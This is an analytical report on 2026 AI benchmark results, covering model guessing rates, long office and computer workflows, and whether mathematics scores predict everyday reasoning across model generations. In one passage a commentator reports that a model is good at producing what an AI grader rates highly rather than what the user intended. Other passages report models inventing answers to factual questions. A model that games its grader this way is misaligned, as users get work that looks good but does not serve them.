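Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. A model that guesses at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate will give about 24 wrong answers to the other 40 and decline 16. One that guesses at Gemini 4 Argon's rate will give about two wrong answers and decline 38. The two models would get the same score on a test that counts only correct answers.

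OpenAI's gold-level model could admit failure on the Olympiad's sixth problem, but the company's models still guessed at facts more than a year later. Recognising a gap in a proof and recognising that one has never seen a fact are different skills, and a model can check a proof by working through it again.

Models guess less when they have documents to consult. Signal65, a technology analyst firm, asked models questions whose answers were not in the documents provided. GPT-5.6 Sol invented answers to 10.3% of the questions, Claude Opus 5 to 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.1 to 0.7%.

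### Long practical tasks

Errands and office work test whether a model can keep going without ruining a task. According to TinyFish, the best score on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, which is close to the 72% that people achieve.

Developers have since moved to longer tasks. Signal65 ran Claude Fable 5.1 through 280 office tasks that a software agent might do. Snorkel AI, a company that funds and lists AI tests, gives results for OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 long computer workflows, and for Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional workflows with checkable outcomes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, in which models work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild real programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI companies, tests whether models have the judgement of a senior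 software engineer, including whether they hold back code that works but is the wrong thing to build.

| Test | Best model listed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signal65's office jobs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 276 of 280 |
| MirrorCode, July 2026 | Not named in the brief | 56% |
| Surge AI's engineering judgement | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, whole workflows | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% |

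These numbers mostly reflect how hard the developers made each test. Small chances of failure also compound, so a model that finishes only 44% of 200-step workflows could still get each step right 99.6% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra was the best model at mathematics but not at these jobs. It got 34.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a little behind Opus 5.5, and 31.1% on Surge AI's test, far behind Sonnet 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon, which guessed least on factual questions, got only 16.1% on Surge AI's test.

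Some failures at practical work don't involve any difficult step. A person who does well at the Olympiad will normally understand a request to book a table, even if they lack social grace. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. Most of the feedback he had seen was negative. This is one commentator's judgement, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also conceded at the release that the company had more to do to make the models "nice to work with".

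### Scoring the predictions about general reasoning

In July 2025, Yuchen Jin said a competent AI intern was "a long way" off, but he gave no date. If he meant several years, he was wrong about well-defined office jobs, which models could soon do competently. A model that finishes 276 of 280 jobs is more dependable than most interns, and few interns could rebuild a large program on their own.

Jin was closer to the truth about open-ended projects. In autumn 2026 the best models still failed more than half of the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. Those tests are stricter than an internship, since a human intern can ask a supervisor for help and would probably also fail many professional tasks. But an intern who misunderstands an instruction usually finds out by asking, and Mowshowitz finds this lacking in GPT-6.2 Astra. Jin also named hallucinations as an obstacle, and the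 guessing rates show that some leading models haven't overcome it.

Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI had predicted that the methods behind the gold-level score would improve other hard-to-verify work in models after GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and record results in web browsing, computer use, science and professional work. The gains extended beyond mathematics and programming, as the prediction required.

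Everyday reasoning improved more slowly than OpenAI's Jerry Tworek had guessed. He expected the first results from the new methods around the end of 2025, but GPT-5.1, released that November, scored 53.2% on SimpleBench, slightly less than GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models use the new methods, so GPT-5.1 may not have used them.

For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the later improvement came from learning to write proofs. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of work on several parts of training. Claude Fable 5.1 did as well on SimpleBench, and Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the two models equal on its general index in September. Yet Anthropic had announced no gold-level Olympiad score in 2025. Either a company could reach the same general level without OpenAI's method, or Anthropic had found a similar method without publicising it.

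Mowshowitz also observes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. Training a model on another model's judgments carries this risk, as o3-mini's generous marks for bad USA Olympiad proofs suggested. OpenAI has not said whether it trained GPT-6.2 Astra this way.

Gary Marcus correctly said in July 2025 that nobody had seen direct evidence that the gold-level model was general. Later results show that general models can improve at mathematics and ordinary reasoning together, but that is a different claim from the one he doubted.

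### How scores move together

A medal could still be a useful sign of everyday ability if models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at other things. People who are good at mathematics do tend to be good at other things, because of the general ability factor. Researchers can check whether the same is true of AI models by comparing many models' scores on many tests.

The usual measure is a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if there is no such relation, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Someone who knew only a model's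 mathematics scores could therefore guess fairly well where it ranked on other kinds of benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for a common factor. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, roughly the same share as the general factor does in people. All the weights listed for the first component were positive. SimpleBench and a practice version of the AIME had weights of 0.27 and 0.28, so trick questions and contest mathematics contributed about equally to the common factor.

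Only the second component differed from what random data would produce, and the difference was borderline. It gave high weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness", because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on models that carry out programming work, and these models were better at that work, and worse at mathematics, than their overall level would suggest.

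Epoch AI's method may exaggerate the common factor. Many models had no score on many of the tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which can make models look more alike than they are. But the rank correlations were also high, and they come only from models that had scores on both tests.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

The larger problem is that the models come from different years. Two invented tests with two models in each of three generations show what can go wrong:

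| Generation | Model | Mathematics | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 25 | 25 |
| First | B | 15 | 35 |
| Second | C | 55 | 50 |
| Second | D | 45 | 60 |
| Third | E | 85 | 75 |
| Third | F | 75 | 85 |

Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at everyday reasoning, even though the correlation of about 0.90 across all six models looks like strong evidence that the two abilities go together. If we subtract each generation's average from its scores, the correlation becomes −1.

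Both patterns are real. The high correlation arises because later models are better at everything, as their developers have more computing power, more data and better methods. The negative one arises because developers within a generation have concentrated on different things. Similarly, taller children know more words in a sample that includes five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds, but height is a poor guide to vocabulary in a class of ten-year-olds.

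If we predict everyday scores from mathematics scores using the straight line that best fits all six models, we get 82 for model E and 74 for model F. The actual scores are 75 and 85. The predictions are roughly right for the generation but put the two models in the wrong order. Principal component analysis has the same problem. If both tests count equally, the first component accounts for 95% of the variation in this example and gives both tests positive weights, so it looks like a strong general ability.

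Somebody who hears about a gold-level score in July 2025 already knows the model's date. To decide whether it is better at everyday reasoning than other models of that summer, they need the correlation among models of about the same age. The pooled correlation can't help them with this. Studies of the general ability factor in people mostly avoid this problem by comparing people of similar ages or adjusting for age.

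Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations, such as one whose models range from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Its newsletter also noted that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its median correlation of 0.73 therefore reflects both the progress of the whole field and any correlation among models of the same generation.

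### Models of the same age

The six public models that MathArena tested on the 2025 Olympiad offer a small check, because they all came out between April and August 2025. This table sets their Olympiad points beside their scores on the SimpleBench leaderboard:

| Model | Olympiad points (out of 42) | SimpleBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 62.4% |
| o3 | 7.0 | 53.1% |
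| o4-mini | 6.0 | 38.7% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 2.9 | 40.8% |

The rank correlation is 0.43, which is positive, unlike the one in the invented example, but weaker than Epoch AI's median. Grok 4 came fifth in mathematics and second on the trick questions. With only six models, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance about one time in five, so the table is compatible with both no relation and a fairly strong one.

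Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering allow another comparison between models of the same age. Its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases beyond that point. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics index keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability, C, from mathematics tests alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160.

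On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI published these results for the two leading models:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General index | 166 | 164 |
| Mathematics | 170, a record | Not given |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

The model with the record in mathematics was thus behind in software engineering, which people often group with mathematics because software can check the results in both. The three-point gap is small, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the rate the general index rose from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (16 points in 13 months). The gap also depends on the choice of tests, since Artificial Analysis had rated the same two models level on its index of programming agents a week earlier.

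The difference between the companies has still lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same tendency in most generations of Claude, although the mathematics gap seemed to be closing. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score was within one point of the general score.

These indices can't show whether mathematics progressed faster than other abilities, because Epoch AI scales the specialised scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, whatever the true pace was. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ because assumptions in the model determine the size of a point, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 160 to 170. The index also measures how hard tests are for AI models, not for people, so it cannot show that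 a model has a human medalist's mix of abilities.

### One ability or many

A large common factor could arise in two ways. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work to improve, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do everything.

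The scores would look much the same in both worlds. In the deep world, a gold-level score would show that the underlying ability had improved, so everyday reasoning should improve without extra effort. In the contingent world, it would show that the company had worked on mathematics, and everyday reasoning would improve only if the company had worked on that too, as large companies usually do.

Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The visual tests also suggest a contingent world. In 2026, models that could help with research mathematics still couldn't count tangled loops, so whatever made them better at proofs did little to help them count loops. But the rise in SimpleBench scores is at least compatible with a deep ability, because it is hard to believe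 that every developer put much work into trick questions.

Epoch AI suggested testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. This is difficult because companies don't disclose their models' training data, so outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model. The best-known failures are also a biased sample, much like the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, because tests on which the best models do badly get more attention.
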